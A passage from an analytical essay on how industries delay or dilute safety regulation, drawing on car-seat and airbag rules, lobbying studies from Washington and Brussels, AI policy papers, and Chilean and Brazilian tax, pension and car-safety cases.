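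The association could instead spend the same $3 million trying to get the weaker rule immediately. Success would save $4 million a year for ten years, or $40 million, so if the probability of success is *p*, the expected gain in millions of dollars is 40*p* − 3. (Like the table, this ignores any compensation the firms would pay under the weaker rule.) Dilution and delay are worth the same when *p* is 45%. Just after a fatal fire, *p* might be only 20%, which makes dilution worth $5 million, a third of the value of delay. If hardly anyone is paying attention, *p* might be 70%, and dilution is worth $25 million.

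Delay therefore mostly suits an industry that would lose if the government decided now but expects better conditions later. It is worth less if attention is unlikely to fade. With no chance of a weaker rule later, delay is worth only $7 million, and dilution becomes the better choice once *p* passes 25%. The same is true if a weaker rule is possible but another fire is just as likely to bring a stricter one that costs $10 million a year, since the two chances cancel out. Dilution also becomes more attractive when a rule will last a long time, because a weak rule saves money every year. If the rule lasts 20 years instead of ten, the break-even probability falls from 45% to 35%.

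An association can pursue both strategies, and its members may not agree on either, since firms that already meet a rule have little to gain from delay. Graco, a car-seat maker that had long run its own side-impact tests, told ABC News that it welcomed the new standards.

### When waiting is reasonable

An industry is sometimes right to ask for more time. A regulator may not yet have a reliable test, and a test that gives different results in different laboratories will fail good products and pass bad ones. The appeals court raised this kind of problem with the airbag test in 1972, and NHTSA's need for a child dummy was another example.

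An early rule may also lead to the wrong design. The interlock angered drivers so much that it set back the programme, and passenger airbags later harmed some children and small adults. But waiting might not have prevented those injuries, since they came to light once the airbags were in use. Regulators can try to avoid the problem by requiring a result and letting firms choose the design. NHTSA did that in 1977, and the firms chose belts that occupants could detach.

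Delay may also lower the cost of complying. A seat maker that knows both the frontal and the side-impact test can redesign a seat once instead of twice. But firms often cut the cost of a safety device because they have to install it, and an indefinite delay removes that pressure, while a fixed date several years away would preserve it.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the main argument against waiting in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which describes a "deny and delay" playbook that industries used in debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies funded research that cast doubt on the risks, then said the evidence was too uncertain to justify action. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a "demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

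Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their AI systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it, for instance by making them register large models, assess risks or report incidents. They accept that poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures. By February 2025, the United States had fully adopted one, a government institute that evaluates AI, and Brazil had only proposed some.

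In the car-seat case, NHTSA had a fair reason not to require a crash test before it had a dummy, but it could have collected better data on injured children from the start.

Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that process rules would burden developers by noting that large developers have already promised to do much of what the rules would require. Others object that process rules will lead to stricter ones, and the paper replies that this would happen only if the information they revealed persuaded policymakers. That may be a good answer for the public, but it also gives a firm with something to hide a reason to fight process rules harder than other firms.

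The historical argument has a weakness because the danger turned out to be real in all four debates. A fair test would also include cases in which industry asked for more evidence and the feared harm never appeared. Calls for more evidence also come from people with no stake in the outcome, and Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who makes them as a single group.

When a rule is delayed for more research, it is useful to ask what evidence is missing, who will gather it and by when. Coleman's trial of 500,000 cars would have at least partly answered these questions, but in 2019 the Department of Transportation's only published reason for the car-seat delay was "additional research and data analysis necessary".

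### Counting industry influence over AI rules

It is hard to measure how often companies use such methods against AI rules. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to measure this with news articles. They listed 27 mechanisms of corporate influence in five categories, including lobbying, the revolving door between government and industry, and claims that play down risks. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 articles. Team members had collected 25 of the articles through their own reading. The other 75 were Reuters stories from a systematic search around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. Two people labelled each article separately and then settled their differences.

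Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and none in 11 of the articles. The most common categories were attempts to influence public debate and research, and what they call "elusion of law", such as ignoring or misreading privacy and copyright law. In 49 articles they found a narrative that justified the behaviour. The most frequent was that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15.

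These figures do not measure how much influence companies have. Birhane and colleagues call their study descriptive and do not claim that the mechanisms changed the rules. The labels also involve a good deal of judgement. Before discussing their choices, the two annotators chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35.

Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers had collected themselves but in only 3% of the Reuters stories. This difference matters most for the study of delay, because Reuters reporters seldom have a story when a regulator grants a petition or a committee chair does nothing. The counts are therefore probably a better guide to what companies argue in public than to how they gain time.

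## Does the evidence show that public attention weakens business?

Culpepper's evidence comes from a few countries and mostly from one area of law. Other political scientists have studied dozens or hundreds of issues, recording what each group wanted and whether it got it. Their results suggest that business does badly when other groups organise against it, but they give less support to the idea that public attention alone weakens business.

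### United business and its visible defeats

Mark Smith's *American Business and Political Power* (2000) examines the US Chamber of Commerce, a peak association that can take a firm stand only on issues that do not divide its members. These tend to be broad questions such as health-care costs, labour law and workplace safety. Smith concluded that the Chamber mostly failed to get what it wanted on these issues, even though its members were united. An issue broad enough to unite all of business usually also mobilises unions, consumer groups and environmentalists. Discussing Smith's work in *Advocates and Interest Representation in Policy Debates*, Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues (2010) note that such issues also tend to attract more attention than others.

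Issues that drew public attention therefore tended to draw organised opponents too, and it is hard to tell which of the two defeated the Chamber. The result still matters for safety rules, because a peak association will mostly fight over the visible ones, while a trade association can work on a narrow technical rule that nobody else has noticed.

### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

The largest study of American lobbying is *Lobbying and Policy Change*, by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009). To find typical issues rather than famous ones, they picked organisations at random from the lobbying register, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist from each to name the last issue he or she had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999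 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

Policy stayed the same on nearly seven in ten issues after two years and six in ten after four. Attention made little difference. The correlation between policy change and salience, an index of media and government attention to an issue, was 0.04 after two years and 0.11 after four, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Neither correlation is statistically significant.

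This is weaker evidence against Culpepper's theory than it looks, because the theory is about whether business gets its way, and business wants change on some issues and not on others. If attention always hurt business, it would make a new safety rule more likely and a tax cut for firms less likely, and the two effects could cancel out in a count of how often policy changed.

Money was also a poor predictor of success. The side that gave more in campaign contributions got its way on 47% of the 64 issues where the team could compare them, and the side that spent more on lobbying did so on 52%. Rich and poor groups often worked on the same side, and a strong campaign tended to provoke a strong response. One of the best predictors of success was whether a side was defending existing policy, as an industry opposing a new safety rule usually is. The data are now more than 20 years old, and Pfaff,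 Baumgartner and colleagues have announced a follow-up that will examine, among other things, whether business has gained an advantage since.

### Opposition and headlines

In *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying*, Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues (2015) returned to the same 98 issues and asked who had faced opposition. When business was opposed, it was less likely to achieve its goals than citizen groups, which promote a cause rather than an industry or occupation. When business was unopposed, it was much more likely to succeed than other unopposed groups. But business lobbying usually drew opposition.

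Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) found a similar pattern in *Interest group success in the European Union*, using a finer measure. They interviewed the officials who had worked on 70 laws that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed between 2008 and 2010. The officials identified 112 disputes and placed each lobbyist's position in each one on a scale from 0 to 100. They also marked the final outcome and the "reversion point", where policy would have ended up if the EU had passed no law. A lobbyist's score is the distance from its position to the reversion point minus the distance from its position to the outcome.

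In a dispute over tyre noise, tyre and car manufacturers wanted no new limit (0 on the scale), and environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all car tyres (100). The reversion point was 0, and the officials put the outcome at 75. The environmental groups therefore scored 100 − 25 = 75, and the manufacturers scored 0 − 75 = −75.

| | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | −1.8 | 25.2 |
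| Share that gained more than 5 points | 39% | 65% |
| Share that lost more than 5 points | 44% | 12% |
| Average score where lobbyists disagreed little | 9.6 | 15.8 |
| Average score where lobbyists disagreed a lot | −8.7 | 28.1 |
| Average score where Parliament was mostly only consulted | 23.6 | 14.1 |
| Average score where Parliament shared the decision | −2.6 | 30.8 |

Business did best where conflict was low or the elected parliament had little say, roughly as a theory of quiet politics predicts. After adjusting for other factors, business did as well as citizen groups when conflict was low, but about 19 points worse at the average level of conflict.

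Yet Dür and colleagues found no clear relationship between lobbyists' success and media attention, which they measured by counting reports in five newspapers. This finding has two limitations. Nearly all the proposals in the sample had appeared in at least two of the newspapers, so the truly obscure ones were missing. The model also tested the effect of attention on lobbyists in general, which could be close to zero even if attention helped citizen groups and hurt business.

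*The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, a later book by Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen, uses new data and reaches the slightly milder conclusion that business is no more influential than other interests.

An industry can lose a dispute that gets little public attention if another industry has a reason to oppose it. One of the 98 Washington issues was a rule to cut the sulphur in petrol. Oil refiners opposed the rule but had trouble arguing against the scientific evidence, and carmakers joined environmentalists in supporting it. Insurers played a similar part to the carmakers in the American airbag dispute.

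### When voters agree with business

Attention should hurt an association only if the people paying attention disagree with it, and often they don't. Flöthe and Rasmussen compared several countries and found that interest groups' positions matched public opinion more than half the time, and that a sizable share of business groups sided with the majority.

*With a Little Help from the People?* (Rasmussen, Mäder and Reher, 2018) examines whether public support helps advocates get what they want. It covers 50 issues from opinion polls in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and uses news reports to identify what advocates had asked for. Those with more public support were more likely to succeed. The effect depended on how many other advocates were lobbying on the issue, and it did not appear for some of the advocates whose influence people fear most. Public opinion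 therefore seems to constrain some powerful advocates less than others, which may help an unpopular industry.

Wealth can also help lobbyists after an issue becomes prominent. *Affluence, congruence and lobbying success in EU climate policy* examined six climate issues, drawing on surveys of lobbyists and on 737 statements in eight European news outlets. Groups with public opinion on their side did better, and so did richer groups.

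The clearest example of business winning a highly public fight is the Swiss vote of June 2015 on an inheritance tax for large estates. Nearly all business associations said the tax would destroy small and medium-sized firms. As Culpepper recounts, the political scientists Patrick Emmenegger and Paul Marx showed that the press picked up this warning and that it helped turn opinion against the tax. About 71% of voters rejected the tax.

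Unity alone does not explain the result, because business was also united when it lost the 2013 vote on executive pay, and it lost a vote on immigration too. The associations probably had an easier task with inheritance tax because they could speak for family firms, whereas in the pay campaign they had to defend the best-paid managers in the country. It is hard to know how many people would have voted against an inheritance tax anyway.

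A carmakers' association can try to fight a crash standard by talking about the price of a family's first car. This will be harder if its opponents can tell voters about someone the standard would have saved.

### Rules that agencies write

Agencies write much of the content of safety rules, and the evidence of business influence on agencies is stronger. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) compared more than 30 US federal rules with almost 1,700 public comments submitted on the drafts between 1994 and 2001. Only business comments influenced the final rules, and their influence grew as their share of the comments increased.

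Draft rules then go to the White House budget office for review, a stage that few voters have heard of. Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied more than 1,500 of these reviews in *Influence and the Administrative Process*. A rule was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied the office, but not when only public interest groups did.

Attention from Congress does seem to matter at this stage. In *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, Yackee (2006) examined 40 rules and 1,444 interest group comments and found that the groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention. Attention from the president had no such effect.

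Ordinary citizens have trouble influencing rules through public comments, and even thousands of letters to an agency may not change the text. When Tran and colleagues collected comments on AI regulation, they excluded 10,452 attachments of less than two pages as unlikely to contain much substance, and individuals had written about 80% of them. They also removed mass campaigns, because earlier research had found that these have little measurable influence on final rules.

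Among the comments Tran and colleagues kept, those from trade associations and coalitions contained about 1.7 times as many citations as comments of the same length from individual firms. Associations and coalitions cited legal sources at 3.3 times the firms' rate and government documents at 2.3 times, but research articles at about the same rate. Tran and colleagues see a division of labour in which firms rely on informal sources while their associations supply the legal and official material. Legal material may well be more useful to an agency than a firm's opinion, because the agency has to be able to defend its rule in court. But these citation counts do not show that any agency changed a rule as a result.

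### What scandals do to public opinion

Experiments can isolate the effect of attention on at least one step of the process, which surveys and case studies cannot easily do because so much else happens during a scandal. For *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee ran panel surveys, which question the same people more than once, in six countries with a total sample of 27,673. In experiments within the surveys, some people read news coverage of bank scandals, and this increased support for financial regulation. According to the project's report on CORDIS, the EU's research database, anger accounted for the effect.

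In a 2021 abstract of this work, Culpepper also reported that coverage linking a scandal to political capture changed people's views most consistently. This suggests that associations' lobbying can become the part of the story that damages them most.

The experiments provide fairly strong evidence that coverage increases support for regulation, since they rule out the possibility that people read it because they already wanted regulation. They do not show that legislators respond, or that public anger lasts long enough for a law to pass.

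Culpepper and Lee's *The Art of the Shitty Deal* follows that later step in the Dodd–Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010. Congressional hearings gave journalists a simple story about how the investment bank Goldman Sachs had made money during the crisis, and its chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, became the face of the industry. The crisis alone had not been enough to produce a strong law, according to Prospect's review of Culpepper and Lee's book *Billionaire Backlash*. If that is right, public attention mattered, but politicians created some of it by holding the hearings.

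### The EU's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, is a useful test case because public attention jumped while legislators were still working on it. The Commission proposed the law in January 2012. In late 2012 and early 2013, internet companies including Facebook and Google ran what Dür and colleagues describe as a massive lobbying campaign, and the European Parliament alone received more than 3,000 proposed amendments.

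In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that American intelligence agencies were collecting data from large internet companies. The following March the European Parliament approved a strict version of the General Data Protection Regulation by 621 votes to 10. The European Commission had proposed a maximum fine of 2% of a company's worldwide turnover, and the final law raised it to 4%.

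In a 2019 study of the law, the political scientists Nikhil Kalyanpur and Abraham Newman argue that rising public attention reduced the influence of foreign multinationals. The timing fits their view, but as with Enron, the scandal also gave legislators new evidence, and it gave Europeans a reason to distrust American companies in particular. The law also had a determined sponsor, Viviane Reding, the commissioner who proposed it. Prospect uses her as an example of the "policy entrepreneurs" who, in Culpepper and Lee's account, can pass laws after a scandal when those laws would fail in normal times. If she had not already proposed the law, the same headlines might have had less effect.

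### Which way does the cause run?

An issue can attract attention because business is already losing. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that this may affect their own data, since the media and government may pay more attention when a change is likely. Only four of their very salient issues ended in significant change, and three of those were major presidential initiatives, which would have made news in any case. An industry that has failed to get its way in private also has more reason to campaign in public.

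Heavy lobbying may create public attention. In the same study, sides with more resources tended to work on more salient issues, with a correlation of 0.25. This could be because well-funded groups attract journalists or because prominent issues attract well-funded groups.

The choice of cases causes another problem. Researchers who study scandals pick memorable ones, which tend to be those that had consequences. Long lists of cases can have a similar bias. The Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reports on 790 significant changes in American domestic policy since 1945, for which historians often credit interest groups. A change that an association prevented cannot appear on such a list.

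Cases in which business keeps an issue off the agenda are even harder to count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 safety problems that a rule could address, and that business keeps 70 of them off the agenda. Of the 30 that reach the legislature, business defeats ten proposals and loses on 20. A study of legislative proposals would find that business lost two-thirds of the time, although it got its way on 80 of the 100 problems. Dür and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only the stage after the Commission makes a proposal. They argue that business strongly opposed many of the proposals, so it evidently did not control the agenda. This opposition shows that business sometimes failed to keep issues off the agenda, but not how often it succeeded.

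The Washington study reduces this problem by including issues that only one lobbyist cared about, but it still misses issues that nobody raised. Existing policy may also reflect earlier lobbying, as Baumgartner and colleagues point out, so a group that only preserves that policy may be protecting what it won before.

A better test would follow many rules over time and look for moments when an unrelated event, such as a war or an election, drew the public's attention away. If the rules then became weaker, the drop in attention would be the likely cause. Neither the Washington study nor the EU study was designed to do this.

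### Effects on a rule's strength

The evidence on the strength of rules supports a narrower claim than Culpepper's. Business gets less of what it wants when organised opponents take part, and public attention probably helps to bring them in. Attention matters less when voters sympathise with business, and it may never reach the officials who write the technical details.

The finding that business usually loses in Brussels is compatible with lobbying that greatly weakens rules, because Dür and colleagues measure success from the point where no new law exists. If that point is 0, and lobbying cut a strict Commission proposal from 100 to 30, an industry that wanted no rule would score −30 and count as a loser, even though its association had removed 70% of the rule.

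### Effects on a rule's timing

Most of this research records what governments decided but not when. The Washington study is the main exception, and it found long delays, which favour anyone who gains from waiting. Lobbying continued beyond the first two years on 87 of the 98 issues and lasted at least six years on 62. Salient issues were hardly more likely than obscure ones to lead to a new policy within two years, so attention alone does not seem to speed up decisions much. Business associations may have caused some of this delay, but Congress is slow even on issues that business wants settled.

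An association in Brussels has less reason than one in Washington to hope that a proposal will die. Of 125 laws that the Commission proposed in 2008, the EU had completed 108 by the time Dür and colleagues wrote, and only eight had lapsed or been dropped. The comparison is rough, because many of the American issues never became formal proposals. If a law is very likely to pass, an association has to concentrate on its content and its dates.

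An industry can fail to get the content it wants in a law and still have a long time to prepare, as happened with the EU's data protection law. The EU adopted it in April 2016, more than four years after the proposal, and gave companies two more years to comply. It applied from May 2018, nearly five years after Snowden's revelations. Lobbying probably explains part of the delay, but member governments also had to agree on the text.

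## What does research on Latin America show about when business prevails?

The statistical studies above come from the United States and Europe. Latin America is a useful test because the strength of business associations varies widely between its countries, and because presidents there often control which economic bills congress considers. Most of the research covers taxes, trade and pensions rather than safety rules. But some of it includes proposals that governments dropped before announcing them, which the counts from Washington and Brussels miss.

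### How governments built and broke business associations

In the mid-twentieth century, Brazil and Colombia were the largest coffee producers in Latin America, but only Colombia's growers were a major political force. Schneider, in *Business Politics and the State in Twentieth-Century Latin America* (2004), traces the difference largely to decisions that officials made in the 1920s. In 1924, Brazilian officials created a Coffee Institute, which ran much of the sector without organised participation by growers. Four years later, Colombian officials gave a new growers' association, Federacafe, responsibility for marketing, infrastructure and credit, and control of a dedicated tax. Federacafe eventually employed about 3,500 people, and some Colombians saw its head as the second most powerful man in the country.

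Schneider generalises from such cases that "states organized or disorganized business". Governments forced firms to join associations, gave associations public money and special access to officials, or banned them. Ministers were most likely to help business organise during crises, when they needed its support, and these crises clustered in the 1930s and 1940s and in the 1980s and 1990s. Latin American governments often supplied the compulsion or separate benefit that Olson thought large groups need to organise.

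Schneider focuses mainly on voluntary associations that cover several unrelated industries. These became strong in Mexico, Chile and Colombia but stayed weak in Argentina and Brazil. Argentina's industrial association, the UIA, was quite strong by the 1940s, but President Juan Perón outlawed it and created rivals, and later governments alternated between repressing the UIA and repressing its rivals. Brazil's compulsory associations were among the richest in the region, but the national body for industry gave each state one vote, so a tiny rural state had as much say as São Paulo, whose members produced at least half of the country's industrial output.

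Threats could also bring firms together. Schneider finds that threats from reformist governments strengthened Chile's business associations between 1964 and 1973. If that is typical, a noisy period may leave business better organised for the quiet one that follows. Culpepper's theory does not include this effect.

Strong associations also changed how governments worked. Mexican officials and business representatives met thousands of times to agree on positions for the North American Free Trade Agreement talks, whereas officials in Brazil and Argentina negotiated their common market, Mercosur, largely without business.

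Schneider uses "strength" to mean an association's resources and its ability to reconcile its members, not its influence on policy. Staff numbers are only a rough guide even to that, since Chile's strong peak association, the CPC, had about eight employees and the weak UIA about 50. Business can be powerful even where its associations are weak, because firms in democracies can also invest in campaign contributions, personal networks, lobbying and corruption, as Schneider points out in *Business Politics and Policymaking in Contemporary Latin America*. Schneider's comparison is also of little use for judging single industries, so Brazil's carmakers may be well organised even if Brazilian business as a whole is not.

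### Instrumental and structural power

Latin America has some of the world's most unequal democracies, but its rich generally pay very low taxes. Fairfield's *Private Wealth and Public Revenue in Latin America* (2015) uses hundreds of interviews to compare attempts to raise those taxes in Chile, Argentina and Bolivia. It explains the results using the two kinds of power introduced earlier, and identifies sources of each that researchers can look for.

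| Source of power | What a researcher can look for |
|---|---|
| **Instrumental: relationships** | |
| Party ties | A party that regularly defends business in congress |
| Consultation | Regular meetings between ministers and associations |
| Recruitment | Business people in ministries or congress |
| Informal ties | Officials who are friends or former colleagues of business leaders |
| **Instrumental: resources** | |
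| Cohesion | Industries that lobby together for the same position |
| Expertise, media access and money | Technical staff, press coverage, campaign donations |
| **Structural** | |
| Expected loss of investment | Officials who believe that a particular reform would reduce investment |

Structural power comes from investment decisions that firms make separately. If a tax makes a mine less profitable, each investor may build elsewhere, and a minister who expects this may drop the tax. Even a large or mobile industry lacks this power unless the reform gives firms a reason to invest less and officials expect them to do so.

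Policymakers' beliefs about a reform's effects are open to persuasion, since even economists may disagree about them. Fairfield (2016), in *Structural Power in Latin America*, notes that business regularly claims that taxes will hurt investment and that policymakers do not always believe this. They are more likely to believe it when the warning comes from people they know well or regard as experts. Lobbying can even create a worry that officials did not have before. This makes the two kinds of power hard to separate, because a researcher needs to know what officials thought before business spoke to them.

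Fairfield argues that business can influence a policy if either kind of power is strong, but that it wins more, and more consistently, when it has several sources of both.

### Why Argentina raised taxes and Chile did not

After Chile's return to democracy in 1990, centre-left governments faced a united opposition. The CPC coordinated lobbying across industries, and two right-wing parties defended the low-tax model of the former dictator, Augusto Pinochet. Electoral rules and senators designated by Pinochet gave the right enough seats to block bills during the 1990s. The Finance Ministry often consulted association leaders before sending a tax bill to congress and dropped options that would provoke strong opposition. Drawing on interviews with former finance ministers, a budget director and other former officials, *The Political Economy of Progressive Tax Reform in Chile* (Fairfield, 2014)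 concludes that governments held back tax increases that senior officials thought desirable.

Argentina's business associations were divided, and no comparable party supported business. Between the early 1990s and the mid-2000s, Argentina's corporate tax rate rose from 20% to 35%, the highest in the region, compared with 17% in Chile as late as 2009. Argentina's revenue from direct taxes, mainly those on income, profits and wealth, grew from less than 2% of GDP in 1992 to almost 6% in 2005, while Chile's stayed at about 4.3%. Some of Argentina's gain was catching up from a low starting point. But Argentina raised its corporate tax in the 1990s even though investors could easily move their money abroad, which counts against the view that mobile capital always keeps taxes low.

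Argentine business still won some disputes. Farmers' protests forced the government to revoke an export tax increase in 2008, for example, and an exemption for interest income stayed in place.

Interviews about abandoned proposals are a good way to study agenda control, but a former minister may blame business for the failure of a reform that the government never much wanted. Chile also had less reason to raise taxes between 2006 and 2009, when high copper prices brought the government plenty of revenue. Business power probably explains much of the difference between the two countries, but not in every year.

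Fairfield argues that salience theories underestimate the ability of the rich to resist taxes. In many cases, tax policy followed their interests despite intense media coverage, and Chile's 2004 attempt to impose a copper royalty failed even though the issue was prominent.

Another Chilean case fits Culpepper's theory much better. During the 2005 presidential campaign, Joaquín Lavín, a right-wing candidate, blamed the government for inequality. President Ricardo Lagos replied by challenging right-wing parties to help repeal a tax break for wealthy shareholders. Tax agency data showed that 0.5% of adults received 72% of the benefit. Lavín accepted, business complained, and congress abolished the tax break in less than a month. An earlier bill against tax evasion had been stuck in congress for almost a year.

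An election was close, and Lavín would have looked like a hypocrite if the right had refused. Most tax bills do not put politicians in that position. Fairfield and Garay (2017) explain in *Redistribution under the Right in Latin America* that taxing the rich helps poorer voters only indirectly, so politicians who oppose it run little risk at the polls unless somebody connects the tax to a benefit voters can see.

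### Chile's 2014 tax reform

Chile's students made that connection. Their protests led to a major tax reform, but business still won important changes to it.

The main dispute was over profits that a company keeps instead of paying out to its owners. A Chilean company that made $100 in profit in 2013 paid $20 in corporate tax. If it paid the profit out to an owner in the top tax bracket, 40%, the owner owed another $20. If it kept the profit, the owner could put off that second payment indefinitely. Michelle Bachelet, the centre-left candidate in the 2013 presidential election, proposed to raise the corporate rate to 25%, cut the top personal rate to 35% and tax owners on all profits at once. For an owner in the top bracket, the total tax on $100 of retained profit would rise from $20 to $35, while the tax on $100 paid out would fall from $40 to $35. The end of the deferral mattered more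 than the new corporate rate to owners who left their money in the company.

The reform's history began in 2010, when Sebastián Piñera, a right-wing president and one of Chile's richest businessmen, raised the corporate tax from 17% to 20% to fund reconstruction after an earthquake. He promised to reverse the rise by 2013. But in 2011 and 2012, students held mass protests for better public education and demanded that the rich pay for it. Under this pressure, Piñera made the 20% rate permanent.

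In Chile's 2013 presidential campaign, Bachelet promised a tax reform worth 3% of GDP to finance education. Business warned that it would hurt investment, growth and jobs, but in a much milder tone than it had used against smaller tax increases. Fairfield, writing in March 2014, judged that business had come to see a significant increase as inevitable. The election had also given Bachelet's coalition 21 senators to the right's 17.

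Bachelet introduced the bill shortly after taking office that March, and it passed the lower house easily. By then the economy was slowing, and business argued that the reform would reduce investment further. No mass movement campaigned for the bill while congress considered it. In the Senate, the government compromised to win over Christian Democrats in its own coalition. With 38 senators, two defections would have been enough for a tie. The final Senate vote was 33 to 1, according to *Chilean Activists Change the Rules of the Game*, an article in the activist publication ZNetwork. Bachelet signed the law in late September.

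Fairfield writes that the government gave way on core aspects of the bill that business opposed. A student leader complained that employers could threaten a slowdown that they would cause by not investing, "a kind of negotiating position that is disgraceful for a democracy". But the reform still aimed to raise $8.3 billion a year, according to LatinNews' *Bachelet hails historic tax reform* (2014). That was roughly the 3% of GDP that Bachelet had promised, so business seems to have changed the design of the reform more than its size.

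Fairfield attributes the concessions largely to structural power. In the previous two decades, party ties, unity and consultation had mattered more. After the right lost seats, fear of a slowdown gave business another way to influence the government, which illustrates why business influence is steadier with both kinds of power. But the evidence does not fully separate the two kinds of power. Christian Democrats may have worried about investment, or they may have been more sympathetic to business than the rest of the coalition.

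Business did not delay the reform much, since the bill became law within about six months. The government had already planned to phase in the changes to calm investors, so business had less need to ask for more time.

### A pension industry that prepared in advance

Chile's private pension system has kept its basic design through much louder protests. Under Pinochet's dictatorship, workers began to save for retirement in individual accounts managed by newly created private companies. *Poder empresarial en el Chile posautoritario*, a study of the years 1990 to 1994, examines why a centre-left coalition then kept the system.

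Private pensions survived for decades even though most voters were unhappy with them. In *How to Build and Wield Business Power*, Bril-Mascarenhas and Maillet (2018) explain that the industry invested in political power over many years, then used it to outmanoeuvre opponents who openly challenged the rules. In their account, both were necessary. Because they cover the 1980s to the 2010s, they can follow the same industry through calm and contested periods more directly than Culpepper's comparison of countries does.

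Chile's pension companies later faced serious challenges. The country passed a pension reform in 2008, and in 2014 the head of the companies' association protested that no industry could withstand three structural changes in so short a time. In December 2015 the association chose a former adviser to the Lagos government as its general manager. Crowds marched against the companies in August 2016. Organisers claimed 600,000 people took part, while the police counted 80,000. In 2017 one company held its first assembly for the workers who saved with it, as part of the industry's effort to regain legitimacy.

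The system may also have survived because replacing it would be expensive or because workers feared losing control of their savings. Studying an industry that survived favors a theory of lasting business power, and a fuller test would include industries that made similar investments and lost anyway.

Still, this research suggests that an association may also gain from delay even if the public stays interested, because it can use the time to hire former officials, build contacts and improve its reputation.

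### Attention opens the agenda

The Latin American cases support a modest change to the salience theory. Public attention can force a government to propose a reform, but organised business may still shape its content unless another organised group keeps up the pressure. Fairfield's *Structural power in comparative political economy* (2015) argues that electoral incentives can counteract business power, but that popular mobilisation matters more.

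| Reform | Where public pressure came from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chile, copper royalty, 2004 | An already prominent issue | Failed |
| Chile, shareholders' tax break, 2005 | A presidential campaign | Congress repealed it in under a month |
| Chile, tax reform, 2014 | Protests before the bill, but not during it | Passed after concessions to business |
| Bolivia, taxes on foreign oil and gas firms, mid-2000s | Mass protests for higher taxes | Large increase |

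In the same period, Bolivian business defeated a wealth tax that no comparable movement had demanded. The comparison is imperfect because the oil and gas companies were foreign, which made them an easier target. But it agrees with the results from Washington and Brussels, where organised opposition also hurt business more clearly than news coverage did.

These cases do not refute Culpepper, who never claimed that business loses every fight that draws public attention. They suggest that researchers should measure attention separately at each stage of a reform, since a count of news stories over Chile's entire reform could easily hide the absence of protests in 2014.

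### Differences from Europe

In Chile, only the executive can propose tax laws, and legislators can accept or reject them but not amend them. Associations therefore have the most to gain from lobbying the Finance Ministry before it drafts a bill, and later changes come from bargaining with ministers. In the EU, the Commission also proposes the laws, but members of the European Parliament can amend them, and they proposed thousands of amendments to the data protection law. Chile's restriction applies to taxation, so an association might have to lobby more widely on a safety bill.

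Consultation in Chile was also largely informal. The managers Culpepper studied often worked through committees with a membership list and a published report, while a conversation between a minister and an association leader may leave no record. The difference is one of degree, since European officials also talk to lobbyists privately.

Reliance on foreign investment distinguishes Latin America from Europe less than one might expect. Ireland and Hungary also depended on foreign firms, while Argentina and Bolivia raised taxes on businesses that could have invested elsewhere.

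### From taxes and pensions to safety rules

A company's threat to invest elsewhere should often be weaker against a safety rule than against a tax. A company can avoid a country's corporate tax by building its factory abroad, but a crash standard usually applies to every new car sold in the country, including imports. The threat is more credible if adapting local factories to the rule is expensive, or if the rule covers how firms develop a product as well as what they sell.

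Safety rules also tend to divide business more than taxes do. A rise in corporate tax affects nearly every industry, so Chile's peak business association, the CPC, had good reason to oppose it on behalf of all of them. A car standard mostly affects carmakers, and insurers may support it, so the strength of the carmakers' trade association probably matters more than that of the peak association. Safety campaigners may also find it easier to mobilise voters, because they can point to someone who was hurt, while the benefits of a tax on the rich depend on how the government spends the money.

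In other ways, business may have a greater advantage on safety than on tax. Chile's tax agency could work out for itself who benefited from the shareholders' tax break, which made the government's case hard to rebut. A safety regulator usually depends on manufacturers for comparable evidence, and officials often settle the details of a safety rule after protests have ended.

The lesson about gradual change probably applies best to technology safety rules. Chilean governments often made a tax increase acceptable by phasing it in or calling it temporary, much as safety regulators offer long lead times. But every increase they called temporary was later renewed or made permanent, and business learned to resist even small increases. This lends some support to the objection that process rules, such as a duty to report incidents, lead to stricter ones.

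## When did carmakers' delay succeed in Brazil and Mexico?

Brazil required airbags and antilock brakes in all new cars from January 2014. Three weeks before the deadline, the finance minister suggested a delay of one or two years but dropped the idea within a week. In 2020 Brazil's traffic council postponed another car safety rule by about two years, apparently with little public reaction. Mexico did not need to postpone its 2016 standard, because the original text already included a long lead time.

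### Brazil's rule on airbags and antilock brakes

Brazil's Congress first included an airbag requirement in the 1997 Traffic Code, but President Fernando Henrique Cardoso vetoed it, arguing that applying it to every vehicle would create technical problems. According to the Chamber of Deputies' *Chamber approves obligatory airbags for new and imported cars* (2009), carmakers resisted a new bill in 2009 because they thought the cost would put buyers off basic models. Supporters replied that mass production would make airbags cheaper, as it had with three-point seat belts. The bill became law that year.

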